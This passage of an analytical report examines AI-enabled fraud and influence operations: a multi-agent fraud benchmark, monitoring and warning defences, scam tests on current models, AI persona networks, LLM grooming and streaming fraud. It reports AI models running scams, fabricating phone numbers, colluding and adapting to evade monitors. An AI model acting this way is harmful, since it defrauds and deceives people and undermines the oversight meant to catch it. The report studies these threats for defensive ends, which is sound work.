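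The paper also reports a strong correlation between a model's general capability and its success at fraud. Models at the bottom of its capability index defrauded very few agents, but the correlation is weaker among the most capable ones. The top model, o4-mini, defrauded 6 per cent of agents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored about the same as DeepSeek-R1 on the index, defrauded 5 per cent. Refusals don't explain this, because the models almost never refused, apart from Llama 3.1 405B, which often chose to do nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusal rate, for example, was 0.3 per cent.

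### Dialogue length, group size and the victims' model

Fraud succeeded more often in longer conversations. DeepSeek-R1's success rate was 10.8 per cent at 5 rounds of dialogue, 26.5 per cent at 10, 37.3 per cent at 20, 43.3 per cent at 30 and 60.2 per cent at 40. Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 10.2 to 76.5 per cent over the same range. Ren and colleagues suggest that long dialogues may weaken a model's ability to recognise fraud.

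DeepSeek-R1's five percentages are probably running totals from one set of conversations, showing how many had ended in fraud by each point. All five fit counts out of the same total (83 conversations or a multiple of 83) to within a tenth of a point, and the last equals the model's overall success rate. A running total cannot fall, so the increase alone does not show that victims become more vulnerable. For that, the chance of payment in the next round would have to grow among those who have not yet paid. Between rounds 5 and 30 it fell: about 18 per cent of the remaining conversations ended in fraud in rounds 6 to 10, 15 per cent in rounds 11 to 20, and 10 per cent in rounds 21 to 30. It then jumped to 30 per cent in rounds 31 to 40, which the paper does not explain.

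The share of benign agents defrauded also depended on the ratio of malicious to benign agents. Ten malicious agents running on DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 12 per cent of a population of 100 benign agents (12 victims), 7.5 per cent of 200 (15 victims) and 1.4 per cent of 500 (7 victims). The first fall is due entirely to the larger population, since the number of victims rose slightly. With 500 benign agents, the number of victims fell too, and the malicious agents' success rate in conversations dropped from about 45 to 21 per cent. A ratio of one fraudster to ten users is high for a real platform, so the main results probably overstate the share of users that a group this small would defraud.

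When the researchers kept the ratio of malicious to benign agents at one to ten and enlarged the population tenfold, to 1,100 agents, fraud spread more slowly at first. After 50 steps the malicious agents had defrauded 7.4 per cent of benign agents, against 13 per cent in the small population. After 100 steps they had defrauded 16.5 per cent, against 18 per cent in the small population.

In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of group size in a simulated market where agents exchange messages and trade. In their main scenario, harmful agents run a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up an asset to profit from the inflated price. The society "collapses" when harmful messages spread widely and either prices are badly distorted or trading dries up. A fixed number of harmful agents did less damage as the society grew, much as ten fraudsters had little effect among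 500 users. But the share of harmful agents needed for a 50 per cent chance of collapse fell from 4.7 per cent in a society of 100 (about 5 agents) to 2.2 per cent in one of 2,000 (about 44 agents).

In the market simulation, a smaller share of harmful agents was enough to collapse larger societies, but the fraud benchmark shows no such effect. This may be because a market price affects everyone at once, while each fraud needs its own victim. The two studies agree on the effect of message reach. Zhang and colleagues found that letting messages travel further lowered the share of harmful agents needed for collapse, whereas making agents more inclined to follow others barely changed it.

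The model running the victims made more difference than group size did. When DeepSeek-V3 ran the malicious agents, they defrauded 11 per cent of benign agents running on Qwen2.5-32B, 4 per cent of those on the larger Qwen2.5-72B, and 1 per cent of those on DeepSeek-V3. In the last case the same model ran both groups and had also written the initial posts, so it may have found the fraud unusually easy to recognise. Still, the headline figure of 41 per cent depends as much on how easily Qwen2.5-32B is defrauded as on DeepSeek-R1's skill at fraud.

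### Warnings, monitoring and shared information

Ren and colleagues tested three defences. The changes in the two measures were:

| Defence | Malicious model | Benign agents defrauded | Conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | DeepSeek-V3 | 15% → 10% | 45.8% → 50.0% |
| Warnings | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 10% → 8% | 52.9% → 46.2% |
| Monitoring and bans | DeepSeek-V3 | 15% → 3% | 45.8% → 6.7% |
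| Monitoring and bans | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 10% → 2% | 52.9% → 16.7% |
| Information sharing by all benign agents | DeepSeek-V3 | 15% → 2% | 45.8% → 12.5% |

The starting value for DeepSeek-V3 is uncertain because the paper gives its R_pop as 11 per cent in the main results, 12 per cent in the test of ratios and 15 per cent here, although R_conv is 45.8 per cent each time. If the starting value was 11 per cent, warnings would have prevented almost none of the fraud, while the other two defences would still have prevented most of it.

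Halfway through the run, the platform attached warnings to every malicious post and began alerting users in private chats that the other user might be attempting a scam. Warning labels were the weakest defence here, although they had been the best in the earlier misinformation experiments. This may be partly because they started late, since agents who paid before the warnings began still count as victims.

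The rise in DeepSeek-V3's conversation success from 45.8 to 50 per cent is too small to show that malicious agents adapt to warnings, though the researchers call it a dangerous signal that they do. A run has about 24 conversations, so a difference of 4.2 percentage points corresponds to a single conversation.

In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), participants listened to simulated scam calls, and warnings that predicted what the caller would say next raised their suspicion more than the alternatives did. The participants knew in advance that a call might be fraudulent, and the experiment measured suspicion, not payments.

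For the monitoring defence, DeepSeek-V3 gave each account a risk score based on its public posts and comments, without access to private chats, and removed accounts above a threshold. All the accounts it removed were malicious (precision 1.0), but it missed about a quarter of the malicious accounts (recall 0.745). An appendix reports a recall of about 90 per cent before malicious agents adapted and about 75 per cent after they had seen what banned accomplices had posted, so 0.745 may be the figure after adaptation.

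One account that escaped detection mostly posted about art and charity but occasionally made urgent requests for money. The monitor picked up the requests but classified the account as benign because most of its activity looked normal. Perfect precision is easier to achieve when one account in eleven is malicious than on a platform where fraudsters are rare.

*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, gives another reason not to generalise from the monitor's success. In one of its tests, a language-model monitor cut the success rate of attacks through compromised agents by 60 percentage points but had no effect on collusion. The colluding agents made up three-quarters of the group, however, far more than on a platform with a small malicious minority. In the fraud benchmark, the malicious agents also published offers that looked suspicious even when each account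 was read separately. A monitor that reads accounts this way would have less evidence if each colluding agent's own behaviour looked normal.

In the third defence, the researchers changed the prompts of some or all of the benign agents to encourage them to post warnings and tell others privately when they detected a fraud or fell for one. The result was almost as good when half of the benign agents took part as when all did. But a prompt about reporting fraud may also make the agent that reads it more suspicious, even if nobody sends it a warning. Giving agents the same prompt but preventing them from sharing information would show how much the sharing itself contributes. In some ordinary runs, a few benign agents blocked and reported fraudsters or planned joint posts about online safety without such instructions.

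### Newer models and human targets

The models in the benchmark date from 2024 and 2025, and every victim is a language model. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the group experiment with 2026 models or human targets. Shanghai AI Laboratory, where several of the researchers work, included an earlier account of the experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The abstract of the updated edition (2026) lists five areas of risk, which do not include multi-agent fraud. Tests of single agents have used more recent models and human participants, but they can check only the persuasion part of the benchmark, not the collusion.

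In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) asked ten current models to run a common scam in which a seller offers free furniture and collects a delivery fee in advance. The same model played both the seller and the buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61 per cent), and half of these payments came by the third turn. Fraud therefore does not require a long conversation, at least when the sum is small and the buyer wants the goods.

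Newer models also vary more in their willingness to take part than the benchmark's models did. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually dropped the scam and agreed to payment on delivery, so buyers paid it in advance in only 25 of 120 conversations, compared with 99 of 120 for Kimi K3. Squire's prompt never used the word "scam", whereas the benchmark's prompt states that the agent is carrying out a financial scam, so current models might refuse the benchmark's prompt more often.

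As in the benchmark, payment depended heavily on the type of buyer. Three types paid in 87 to 92 per cent of the conversations in which the seller played along. The fourth, a guarded buyer who wanted evidence of a real person behind the account, paid in 21 per cent. Kimi K3 gave this buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations and was paid in all of them. The guarded buyer would also have accepted a profile with some history, which a colluding group could make more convincing by having other accounts vouch for the seller. Squire did not test groups, and the buyers were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation.

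In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners. They believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers (about ten), and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent (about four). The comparison with professional scammers is loose because the partners recommended different apps and the human partners had only six hours of training. The experiment shows that an AI agent can keep up a false identity for a week and then get some people to do what it asks, though installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending money.

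Gressel and colleagues also interviewed people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI agents ran from start to finish. Once a worker had won a victim's trust, senior staff took over to extract the money.

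## False people on social media

The operators of an influence operation give each account the name, face and habits of an ordinary person, so that a message from one source looks like the opinion of many. Unlike a fraudster, who has to win each victim's trust separately, they can affect people who never talk to the accounts, because those people see the likes, follower counts and replies the accounts produce.

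### How a false crowd changes what others see

A new account has no followers and looks suspicious, so operators begin by making it seem established. Some buy existing accounts. Others "warm up" new ones by having them behave like ordinary users for a while. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes election software that does this. The accounts then gather real followers, for instance by posting popular memes.

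Next, the accounts react to one another's posts. A recommendation system that favours posts that get reactions then starts showing them to users who follow none of the accounts. If some of these users respond, their genuine reactions spread the posts further.

False accounts can make a view look more widely shared than it is by replying in its favour. If 30 real users who reply to a post are evenly split and ten false accounts all reply on one side, that side has 25 of the 40 replies, or 62.5 per cent. Most readers see only the first few replies. If the platform sorts replies by likes, the ten accounts can like one another's, giving each reply nine likes, which may be enough to fill every visible place.

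*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, treats false agreement as a central danger. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. They worry that AI agents could plant the same claim in communities that normally disagree, making it look like a consensus across party lines.

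A simulation from Filippo Menczer's group at Indiana University suggests which of these steps matters most. Truong, Lou and colleagues published it in 2024 as *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*. The simulated accounts, which use no language model, follow one another in a network copied from real Twitter users. Each account sees a short feed and posts or reposts messages that differ in quality and appeal. The false accounts post only low-quality messages. The researchers varied how many genuine accounts follow the false ones (infiltration), how appealing the false accounts' messages are (deception) and how much they post (flooding).

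In the simulation, infiltration was the tactic most likely to make low-quality messages go viral, and flooding added to the damage. Accounts with very large followings made the whole network more vulnerable. Targeting particular users, such as influential ones, did less harm than spreading the effort widely. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect AI agents to map communities and win followers with tailored appeals. The simulation supports their concern about infiltration but gives less reason to fear precise targeting. It measures the quality of circulating messages, not their effect on people's beliefs.

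### Two early networks

The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* reports that in 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Menczer found more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT. They called the network fox8, after a website it promoted. The accounts posted machine-written text and stolen images, replied to and retweeted one another, and advertised dubious cryptocurrency and news sites. The researchers found them because some had posted ChatGPT's standard refusals. That search would have missed a more careful network, so fox8 is little evidence of how common such networks were. Yang and Menczer did not name an operator, but they released a dataset of the accounts, which let other researchers test their findings.

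The US Justice Department (2024) announced in July 2024 that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 accounts on X that belonged to a Russian bot farm. The operators used AI to invent profiles, many of supposed Americans, and used them to promote messages that suited the Russian government. Under this report's three grades, these were centrally managed personas. The department said that the state broadcaster RT had developed the system and that Russia's Federal Security Service operated it.

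The attribution came from a government with an interest in the matter, but it is better documented than most. The department published the affidavits for the search and the seizure, and Canadian and Dutch agencies joined the FBI in a technical advisory. Outsiders can follow the reasoning, but they have to trust the investigators for much of the evidence. X suspended the remaining accounts, so nobody can observe them now.

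### What AI companies and platforms report

Companies that sell access to language models can see operators preparing a campaign, sometimes before any of it appears in public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports on misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its influence cases show the range:

| Target | What the operators used Claude for | Accounts and outlets | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Reach |
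|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiences on six continents | Writing and rewriting articles in a fixed format | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Two |
| Malaysian voters | Building and running software that controls fake accounts; rewriting news | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | Two |
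| Rural Bangladesh | Inventing news in fixed batches | Channels on three video and social platforms | One person in Gaibandha District | Three |
| Iran and foreign audiences | Planning campaigns, designing personas, adapting official material | More than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, among others | People working in or for three state propaganda institutions | Three |
| Central African Republic | Writing scripts, news and posts | A radio station, Telegram channels and local outlets | A media coordinator for the influence branch of the Wagner Group | Four |

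The last column gives Anthropic's rating on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure published by the Brookings Institution. Operations in the lowest category stay within one community on one platform, while those in the highest provoke a concrete response such as a policy change.

The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It had no political position of its own and slanted the same story in opposite directions for different readers, which Anthropic attributes to who was paying. Its sites looked independent, but on one day in September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

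The Malaysian case is the closest to a market in fake platform signals. Users of the software could set how many artificial views a target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account but does not identify who made it. The software's dashboard recorded likes and views in the millions, but Anthropic could not verify these figures, and a company that sells influence has a reason to overstate them.

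In Bangladesh, a program requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The known output of 1,500 headlines and 300 stories equals about 100 such batches. Another script scheduled the finished videos well ahead. Anthropic calls the operation semi-autonomous, and it could have run for a week without its owner. But it would have kept publishing the same kind of material however the audience reacted, so it did not adapt as the definition of a swarm requires. Its Category Three rating on the Breakout Scale also looks too high. That category is for messages that spread beyond their original communities on several platforms, and Anthropic found no evidence that this material reached anyone beyond the accounts that carried it.

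Operators also coordinated by writing talking points, approved sources, banned words and rules for evading detection into shared files that their AI agents reused across hundreds of sessions. The people producing the content then did not need to consult or even know one another. This is still explicit coordination, because the files contain the orders, but it leaves no messages between members for an investigator to find. In another case, an operation that Anthropic describes as aligned with the Iranian opposition group MEK used a shared AI agent to impersonate real people and recruit inside Iran.

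OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a similar mixture of old and new methods. Its February update, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), notes that operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a campaign that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" and says it is based in Israel.

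Outsiders can check only part of such reports. Anthropic published samples of the domains and accounts it found, which anyone can compare with public posts. The evidence linking them to a named company or state consists largely of prompts and account records that only the AI company holds. The Central African case has the best outside support, because the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner supplied the tip and independently confirmed who was involved. The reports also miss operators who run freely downloadable models on their own computers, where no company sees the prompts.

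Social media companies see the accounts but usually not the tools behind them. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers networks from Russia, France, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. The Russian campaign Doppelganger, which Meta first reported in 2022, has relied on volume since late 2024 and puts little effort into personas. Meta's systems usually block its advertisements before anyone sees them. A more elaborate network that Meta linked to the same Russian contractor had 10 Facebook accounts, 7 pages and 4 Instagram accounts. About 1,300 accounts followed at least one of the pages.

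X made a much larger claim in August 2026, when it reported a farm of about 200,000 accounts. Only 200 of them had posted about data centres, so the total does not show the size of a campaign on that subject. Such farms often serve many purposes or customers, and most of their accounts may be idle at any time. Both figures come from X, which ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, so outsiders have little means of confirming them.

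Estimates of how often influence operations use AI vary just as widely. *Why Europe’s Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won’t Stop Russia’s Next Move* (Mako, 2026) reports that the European Union's diplomatic service found AI tools in a quarter of the foreign operations it detected in 2025. Meta told Axios in August 2026 that it finds AI in virtually every network it removes. The difference probably comes more from what each organisation can see and what it counts as AI use than from a sudden change in how often operations use AI.

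### Campaigns run by agents

The best public evidence for more autonomous campaigns is a *New York Times* report of September 2026, which the Indian Express republished as *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*. According to US officials and security researchers, Iran, China and two private companies in Israel built agents from freely available Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. The operators had usually switched off the models' safeguards. A longer version, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that agents handled every stage, from creating accounts to coordinating messages, and that the sources considered the campaigns crude.

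The newspaper did not name the officials, who were not authorised to speak publicly. But two of the campaigns can be compared with other accounts.

The Iranian agents posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, spread memes hostile to the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes an Iranian network with the same disguise and methods and 79,400 followers, so the two reports very likely concern the same campaign. Meta's description is much less dramatic. Meta removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts and said the operators had used AI to make some of the content. Axios did not consider the tactics especially novel.

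Both descriptions may be accurate. Meta can see accounts and posts, whereas intelligence agencies may have seen the software that produced them. The network may also have had more accounts on X and TikTok. But the published evidence shows only a small network with some AI-made content. The claim that agents ran it from start to finish depends on the unnamed officials.

The officials attributed thousands of accounts that discussed Israel's elections to IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv. The accounts posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister. Maor Sellek, a co-founder of the company, replied that this was an experiment to test the safety of AI models and that IntelEye does not run influence campaigns. The Saudi newspaper Okaz summarized the report in *هل تحوّل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سلاح في حرب النفوذ؟* ("Has artificial intelligence become a weapon in the war for influence?").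 It wrote that one of the founders acknowledged buying 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 were active, and said they had limited success in engaging users.

The officials described account creation as one of the automated stages, but if the company bought its accounts, its agents did not have to create them. The posts on both sides of the Netanyahu question are consistent with either an experiment or a campaign to inflame an argument. In either case, the accounts deceived other users, because they addressed real voters without disclosing what they were.

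### How close autonomous swarms are

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues based their warning in *Science* on what the technology makes possible. One operator could direct thousands of personas that adapt locally and synchronise periodically. The agents could test millions of small variations of a message and spread the ones that work. They could also stay in a community for years, slowly changing its language and norms, at a lower cost than any human staff.

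The researchers say these harms depend on how platforms are designed and governed. Their examples of AI already used in politics include deepfakes and invented news outlets in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. These examples show AI producing content, but not agents sharing information, dividing tasks and changing their approach together.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues noted in October 2026 that clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale is lacking. This is consistent with the warning, which concerns what swarms could do rather than what they have been shown to do, and Schroeder and Jonas Kunst worked on both papers. The later paper takes the lack of evidence as a premise and does not base it on a systematic search for cases, so the statement carries less weight than a survey that looked for swarms and found none.

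The agent campaigns in the *New York Times* report are the strongest evidence that working swarms exist. In these campaigns, many agents pursued a common aim with little human direction. Nothing published about them shows whether the agents kept their identities over time, learned from other users' responses or reassigned work among themselves. The campaigns are good reason to think that states and companies are experimenting with swarms, but they do not establish that a working swarm exists.

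Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect the first operations to be mixed, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts, and AI supplying volume and translation. The cases in Anthropic's report fit this description. One reason to keep people involved is that models perform worse in many African languages, which have less data than English, so an agent posing as a local is more likely to make mistakes. The shortage of data also weakens the automatic moderation that might catch the agent, so it does not simply protect speakers of those languages.

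Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, officials feared that foreign operators would use AI to plan campaigns against the elections. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported in October that it was not clear whether the operators were doing so.

### Output and effect on opinion

AI lets operators publish more. In one state-backed campaign that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite, output rose after the operators adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

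The best-known measurement is of a 2016 campaign in which people at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran fake American accounts on Twitter. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues report that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to the agency's posts, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They caution that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout may not capture, and that AI removes some of the limits on cost and speed that held the campaign back.

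There is little evidence that recent operations had a larger effect. Most of the content that Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine engagement, in some cases because the company stopped the operation before it could build an audience. The Iranian network on Instagram did better than most, and Meta called its engagement "meaningful but limited". Follower counts are also a weak measure of influence. Someone may follow a meme account for the jokes and ignore or reject its politics, and none of these reports compares people's opinions before and after they saw the content.

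Counting only direct audiences may also understate an operation's reach. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but these include the journalists, officials and teachers who pass news on to others. A false consensus online could reach a village through a radio programme, with nothing left to show that it came from fake accounts. Anthropic's cases are consistent with this, since operations reached the widest real audiences when state media carried their material. The highest reach rating in the table is for a radio station in Bangui. The Iranian accounts tried something similar by proposing collaborations to news outlets and prominent politicians, but Meta told Axios that none of these attempts succeeded.

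### Websites written for AI systems

Some networks seem to be aimed at software more than people. The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, consists of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in dozens of languages. It published more than 3.6 million stories in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to a NewsGuard count cited in Vinci's *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*. The sites are awkward to use, and few people read them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues infer that the main intended audience is the programs that collect text for language models, and call the strategy "LLM grooming".

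The stories could reach a chatbot's users in two ways. A developer might include them in the text used to train a model, which would reproduce the claims without naming a source. Or a chatbot might search the web while answering a question, find a Pravda page and rely on it. In both cases, copies of a story on many sites can look like independent confirmation, much as fake accounts make an opinion look more widely held than it is.

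NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 with 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33 per cent of the 450 answers and debunked it in about 48 per cent.

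Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues came to a different conclusion later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They questioned four chatbots about pro-Kremlin claims and found that 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. These references were concentrated in answers to questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little besides propaganda, and see little evidence that anyone has successfully groomed the models.

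The two rates measure different things. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had promoted, and a third of its prompts sought false content, so its figure reflects performance under difficult conditions rather than a typical user's experience. The smaller study used fewer chatbots and a short list of questions, so its rates could change considerably with different questions. Neither test can show what is in a model's training data.

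The two explanations are compatible. An operator who publishes on hundreds of sites about a subject nobody else covers is exploiting a data void, and may have chosen the subject for that reason. But the explanations imply different remedies. If training data were the main route, developers would have to filter the text they collect. If the main route is live search on neglected subjects, better ranking of sources and more reliable reporting on those subjects would help more.

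In a case from October 2026, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the video's falsehoods within two weeks. This suggests that the tools found them through live search, since retraining is unlikely to happen that fast. A new accusation is also a natural data void because few outlets have had time to investigate it.

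There is also some evidence for the training route. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite Waight and colleagues (2026), who found Chinese state-coordinated media in collections of training text. When Waight's team trained freely available models further on such material, the models became more favourable to Chinese institutions and leaders. The experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers if enough of it enters training, but not that the Pravda network has done this to any chatbot in public use.

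## Fake reviews, music plays and survey answers

Music services, shops and polling firms also act on counts of responses, and a false response to them can earn money without persuading anyone. A false like on a social network is worth little unless it changes what real people see. But a play on a music service earns a royalty whether or not anyone is listening, and an answer to a paid survey earns a fee whether a person or a bot gave it.

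### The music plays of Michael Smith

From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, collected royalties on billions of plays that nobody heard. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes the scheme largely through his own emails.

Services such as Spotify and Apple Music generally set aside a percentage of their revenue for rights holders and divide it in proportion to plays. Suppose the pool is R, real listeners play songs T times, an artist's songs account for a of those plays, and a fraudster adds f fake ones. The artist then receives

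R · a / (T + f)

and the fraudster receives R · f / (T + f). If 1 per cent of all plays are fake, every honest artist loses 1 per cent of their royalties. The service pays out the same total as before, so the loss falls on other musicians.

Smith bought email addresses in bulk, many in invented names, and used them to open accounts. This was slow, so he paid people in the United States and abroad to fill in the forms. He mostly bought family plans, which cost less per user. To make it look as if different people paid for the accounts, he told a supplier of company debit cards that the invented names were his employees. He loaded the cards with about $1.3 million of his royalties. The accounts ran in browser tabs on rented cloud computers, where small programs called macros played his songs continuously.

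In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of what this would earn:

- 52 cloud accounts × 20 bot accounts each = 1,040 bot accounts
- 1,040 bot accounts × 636 plays a day = 661,440 plays a day
- 661,440 plays × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year

Even playing nonstop, an account with 636 plays a day has an average of only 2 minutes and 16 seconds for each song, so the accounts must have played short songs or cut longer ones off. At half a cent per play, which was Smith's guess at the average, each account would earn about $95 in a 30-day month, several times the price of a subscription. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents per play. That is about two million plays a day, three times his 2017 estimate.

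Smith turned to AI a year after the 2017 calculation because he had too few songs. In March 2018 a distribution company warned him that one of his songs showed signs of fake plays, and in October it announced that it would remove his releases after several services had complained. That month he wrote to two associates that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". He had already tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs.

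The head of an AI music company then began to supply Smith with songs, first a trial batch and soon thousands a week. Under a February 2019 contract, the company delivered 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15 per cent of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. Its head described the product as "instant music". The files had random strings of letters and numbers as names, so Smith generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artists such as "Calm Baseball".

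The AI songs let Smith spread the same number of plays over many more songs. If the 661,440 daily plays he estimated went to a ten-song album, each song would get about 66,000 plays a day. Spread over 100,000 songs, each would get fewer than seven, which is normal for an obscure song. The indictment wrongly states that a billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would give each song only "a couple of" plays. Each would get between 10,000 and 100,000. Spreading plays this way works only if each song's daily count stays low over years, as it did for Smith's songs.

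AI made the songs, and Smith's scripted bots played them. Because one man controlled the bots, this was a Sybil attack rather than collusion between AI agents. An AI agent could now do some of the work that Smith paid people to do, such as filling in registration forms. His case is evidence of how much fake accounts can earn, but it doesn't show what AI agents can do together.

Public accounts have tended to blur this. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) quotes the US Attorney as saying that Smith "exploited super intelligence technology", and explains that her office uses this term in place of "artificial intelligence". Prosecutors also said that in April 2023, family plan accounts on YouTube Music played Smith's songs 81 million times and Taylor Swift's whole catalogue 9.3 million times. The comparison covers only one kind of subscription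 on one service, the kind Smith bought for his bots, so it doesn't show that he had more plays than Swift overall. It does give an idea of his resources, since 81 million plays in a month require about 4,200 accounts at 636 plays a day each. The indictment puts his total at up to 10,000 accounts.

Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. On 6 October Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 46 months, according to MusicRadar's *I betrayed the music community I care so much about*. The federal probation office had suggested 24 months, and the defence had asked for no prison time. Smith must also forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Attack of the Fanboy's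 *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*, which is less than the $10 million in the indictment and the $12 million he had boasted of.

The defence argued that the harm to any one artist was negligible. An industry group, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, replied in a letter to the court that every fake play had reduced the value of every genuine one. Both are right under the royalty formula. A loss of eight million dollars, spread over everyone who shares in the pool, is too small for most victims to notice, so they are unlikely to report it. One of the services concluded as early as March 2019 that Smith was faking plays, but he denied it, and the scheme continued for another five years.

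### How common AI-written reviews are

Reviews earn no money directly, but they change what people buy. In the simulated shop described earlier, colluding buyers used ratings to sell poor goods at high prices. Measuring how often this happens in real shops would require counting fake reviews, but most researchers count AI-written reviews instead. The two groups only partly overlap, because honest buyers also use chatbots to phrase their opinions and paid reviewers can write without AI.

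*Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) covers 30,000 reviews from the front pages of 500 of Amazon's best-selling products. A detector made by Spero's company, Pangram, classed 909 of them, or 3 per cent, as written by AI. Of these, 74 per cent gave five stars and 10 per cent gave one star, compared with 59 per cent and 22 per cent of the reviews it classed as written by humans.

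Pangram sells the detector, so it gains when people worry about AI-written reviews. The figure also depends on how often the detector wrongly flags human text. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred human reviews, about 290 of the 909 would be mistakes, compared with about 29 if the rate were one in a thousand. The excess of five-star ratings would fit with sellers praising their own products, but it could also arise because satisfied customers are more willing to let a chatbot write their reviews.

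Amazon had marked 93 per cent of the AI-written reviews "Verified Purchase". Spero concludes that the badge is no longer a reliable sign of trust, but he doesn't give the share of human reviews that carry it, so the number is hard to interpret. The badge shows that someone bought the product. A seller can get it for a false review by secretly refunding the buyer, but an honest customer who used a chatbot to write a review could have it too.

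A 2023 British government study estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms were fake, whether people or bots wrote them. Amazon claims to have blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews in 2025. This figure is self-reported and covers suspected fakes, so it is better evidence of how many reviews Amazon removes than of how many fake ones get through.

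Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for AI use without detectors. They reasoned that if people use AI to write reviews, the reviews should change when AI gets cheaper or better. Using 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies, they compared the seven days before and after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model.

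Reviews may change from one week to the next for many reasons, so the researchers used verified reviews as a control. Trustpilot links these to a confirmed transaction, which makes them harder to fake. If U is the average rating in unverified reviews and V the average in verified ones, the estimated effect is

(U after − U before) − (V after − V before)

Anything that moves both kinds of review equally, such as a holiday, cancels out. The calculation also allows for lasting differences between companies.

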